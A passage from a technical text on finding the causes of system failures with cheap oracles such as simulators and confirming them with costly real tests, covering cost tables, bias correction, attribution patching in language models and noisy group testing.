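If the simulator's error is systematic, repeating the test produces the same wrong answers and the same four false causes. More runs do not correct a badly placed threshold either. In the noisiest models that Reyd and colleagues tested, fixed-size sampling misclassified 4.5% of interventions with 50 runs each and 5.0% with 200.

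Systematic errors also tend to cluster. A simulator that makes a car's brakes too weak may give wrong answers about every intervention that requires the car to stop. If the reported causes have something in common, it may point to a flaw in the simulator.

An investigator needs a different oracle to expose a systematic error, and a second simulator is often the easiest to add. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* measured how often lane-keeping failures found in simulation also occurred in other simulators. When the search used a single simulator, only 47% of the failures also occurred in others. The figure rose to 70% when the search ran each test in two simulators and favored tests on which they agreed. Finding a flaw that the simulators share requires testing the real system.

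### Screening and confirmation

Real tests use a lot of resources, so a common strategy is to test everything on an oracle that uses fewer, such as a simulator, and confirm the positive results (reported cancellations) on the real system. Suppose a simulated query uses 1 unit of resources and a real one uses 100.

| Strategy | Simulated queries | Real queries | Cost in units | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
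| Test everything on the real system | 0 | 210 | 21,000 | The true cause |
| Test everything on the simulator | 210 | 0 | 210 | The true cause and about four false ones |
| Simulate everything, then confirm the positives | 210 | About 5 | About 710 | The true cause, if the simulator reported it |

Screening and confirmation together cost about a thirtieth as much as testing everything on the real system. The strategy saves money even with a much worse simulator. If 10% of the interventions that had no effect tested positive, about 22 positives would need confirmation, and the total cost would be about 2,410 units.

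The investigator should confirm that a single variable is a cause before discarding the pairs that contain it. Otherwise, the search might skip the pair A and B, and a real test might later show that A is not a cause by itself. Confirming early adds no real queries, because the investigator would have to check A anyway.

Battery researchers have used a similar strategy. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how Attia and colleagues predicted how long batteries would last from their first few charging cycles, which let them screen 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days before validating the results. It also warns that a quick test can lead researchers to select the wrong designs if its bias varies between designs in ways they have not modeled.

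*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses screening to find which passages of a document most influenced a language model's answer. The exact method removes one passage at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. This is slow with a model of 70 billion parameters, so a related model with 8 billion parameters ranks the passages first, and the large model re-scores only the highest-ranked passages. The full set of shortcuts, which includes removing whole paragraphs before individual sentences, can make the calculation more than 300 times faster.

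The screening reduced accuracy. The small model's top ten passages included only 85% of the ones that mattered most to the large model, so the other 15% never reached the second stage.

### What confirmation misses

Confirmation removes false causes but cannot recover a cause that the simulator never reported. If the simulator misses the pair A and B, the investigator will reject the four false causes and have no cause left.

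In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied this problem inside language models. To measure a component's effect exactly, researchers replace its activation with one from a different prompt and run the model again. In the Chinchilla model, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, each of which would need its own run. Attribution patching requires less computation because it estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes.

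These estimates can miss large effects. A component may barely respond to a small change because it is already near its maximum, yet respond strongly when researchers replace its whole activation. Two effects of the same component may also nearly cancel out, so a small error in estimating one makes the total look negligible. Kramár and colleagues corrected for both problems and found more of the important components, but they acknowledge that their improved method can still miss some.

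Spot-checking the negative results can find missed causes, but it is a poor way to find a particular one. If the simulator missed the true pair, it would be one of about 206 negatives. Testing 20 of them at random on the real system would use 2,000 units and have only a 10% chance of including the pair. A 95% chance would require testing 196, nearly all of them.

Spot checks are more useful for estimating how often a simulator misses causes across many investigations. Suppose an investigator uses the same simulator on 50 similar failures and checks ten random negatives from each, using 1,000 units per failure. If 2 of the 500 checked negatives turn out to cancel the failure, the estimated miss rate is 0.4%, or about 41 missed cancellations among roughly 10,250 negatives. With only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to about 150. Still, if confirmation had found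 one cause per failure, this estimate would be a strong warning that the screening was missing many others.

Changing many variables at once can use far fewer units. After confirming the pair A and B, the investigator can change every variable except A on the real system, and then every variable except B. If the failure still occurs both times, any set that cancels it must contain both A and B, so the pair is the only cause. These two tests use 200 units and also show that neither variable is a cause by itself.

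This shortcut assumes that changing more variables never brings the failure back. That assumption was false in the driving scene where removing obstacle 0 prevented the crash, but removing every obstacle except 7, 8 and 9 brought it back. Changing 19 variables at once may also create a situation that the system would never encounter.

Kramár and colleagues use less drastic group tests. They set aside the highest-ranked components, change random subsets of the rest, and calculate how large an effect could still be hidden there. Their calculation assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up. This assumption fails for a pair like A and B, because neither has any effect alone.

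Another option is to make the screening more lenient, for example by treating near misses as positives. Confirmation can remove the extra false causes at 100 units each.

### Correcting the cheap answers

A real test also measures the error in the simulator's answer. An investigator who chooses the tests at random can use these errors to correct results that nobody has checked.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses this approach to estimate how well robots perform. Researchers simulate many situations and run real trials in a random subset of them. In its simplest form, the correction is

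corrected rate = simulated rate in all cases + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired cases.

Suppose a proposed repair prevents a failure in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 random scenes that the investigator also tests on the real system, it works 78% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality. Subtracting that 18-point gap gives a corrected rate of 80 − 18 = 62%. An engineer can use this to estimate how often the repair should work, with a margin of error, but not to identify which individual scenes the simulator got wrong.

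A similar correction works inside language models, where the estimates that take little compute are strongly biased. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that attribution patching's estimates were about twice as large as the exactly measured effects. Halving every estimate would not make them accurate, because they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects.

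Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, many of the errors have the same sign. They measure a small, varied sample of components exactly, find the median error, and add it to every estimate they have not checked. They use the remaining computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates. On a model with 9 billion parameters, 256 exact measurements per layer reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

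The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the largest estimates, which they were measuring anyway, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks. An investigator who confirms only a simulator's positive results should therefore not use those checks to judge its negative results.

Corrections can also carry over from one prompt to another. Correcting for errors learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task. On another task, the same method increased the error by 52% in one of the two models. Zhang and colleagues think this probably happened because they had mostly measured components with large estimates.

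These percentages overstate how much the correction helps in finding causes. In the single-prompt tests, both the corrected and uncorrected methods identified the ten most important components almost perfectly. The correction mainly improved the estimated sizes of the other effects.

Mathematical theory also covers how to divide limited resources between rough tests and accurate tests, which use more resources. Wang, Chen and Wu (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited*, proved limits on the resources needed to find the best of several options when each test can be rough or accurate. *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (2024) found that when there are only two options, each has one best level of accuracy, which all tests of that option should use. Guarantees like these require a known limit on how far the rough answers can be from the accurate ones, which an investigator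 with an unvalidated simulator does not have.

### Group tests with unreliable answers

Group testing saves queries, but a wrong answer about a group affects all its members. In the earlier example of six tests to find one culprit among 64 suspects, a 2% error rate gives an 11% chance of at least one wrong answer, and one is enough to send the search into the wrong half of the remaining suspects.

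*Group Testing* (2019), a survey, covers the case where each result has a fixed chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Testing every item once is then no longer enough. The number of tests has to grow in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of items, because a longer list gives more opportunities for error and each item therefore needs more repetitions. With a 2% error rate and three runs per item, the chance that at least one majority verdict is wrong is about 2% for 20 items but 69% for 1,000. With five runs per item, the chance for 1,000 items falls to about 7%.

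*Noisy Linear Group Testing* (Hintze, Krieg and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact number of tests needed when there are both false positives and false negatives. The search in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (Teo and Scarlett, 2021) still splits groups in half but can tolerate some wrong answers. In the paper's numerical experiments, it used significantly fewer tests than leading methods that choose every test in advance.

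These methods would help if the oracle makes random errors, but not if its simulator gives the same wrong answer every time. They also assume that a group tests positive if it contains any cause of the failure, but in the 20-variable example, a group cancels the failure only if it contains both A and B. A random split into two groups of ten separates A from B 53% of the time, and then neither group cancels the failure, even if the oracle is perfect.

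### The four kinds of oracle compared

The best combination of oracles depends partly on how long each takes to query, which varies widely. A query to the key-theft model took about 20 microseconds. The simulated driving searches by Yaacov and colleagues took roughly 7 to 27 minutes for 400 runs, or about 1 to 4 seconds per run. An average CARLA scenario took 13 minutes.

| Oracle | Cost per query | What an investigator can set | Typical error | How to detect the error |
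|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | High: one or more full runs | Inputs, actions and history, if the earlier state can be restored | Lucky successes, a wrongly restored state, or behavior that occurs only in artificial situations | Placebo replays, comparison of restored and live runs, and control edits |
| Simulator | Seconds to many minutes | Anything the simulator represents, including dangerous situations | Systematic differences in sensors, physics or the behavior of others | The same interventions on the real system, with a second simulator as a partial check |
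| Learned model | Usually low once trained | Any input to the model, though unfamiliar values are risky | Poor predictions for rare interventions, or no use of what actually happened | Comparison with real or simulated interventions left out of training |
| Handwritten or derived causal model | Microseconds for simple equations, up to minutes for a logical solver | Any variable in the model, including witnesses | Missing variables, missing arrows or wrong equations | Experiments on doubtful equations, and comparison of several defensible models |
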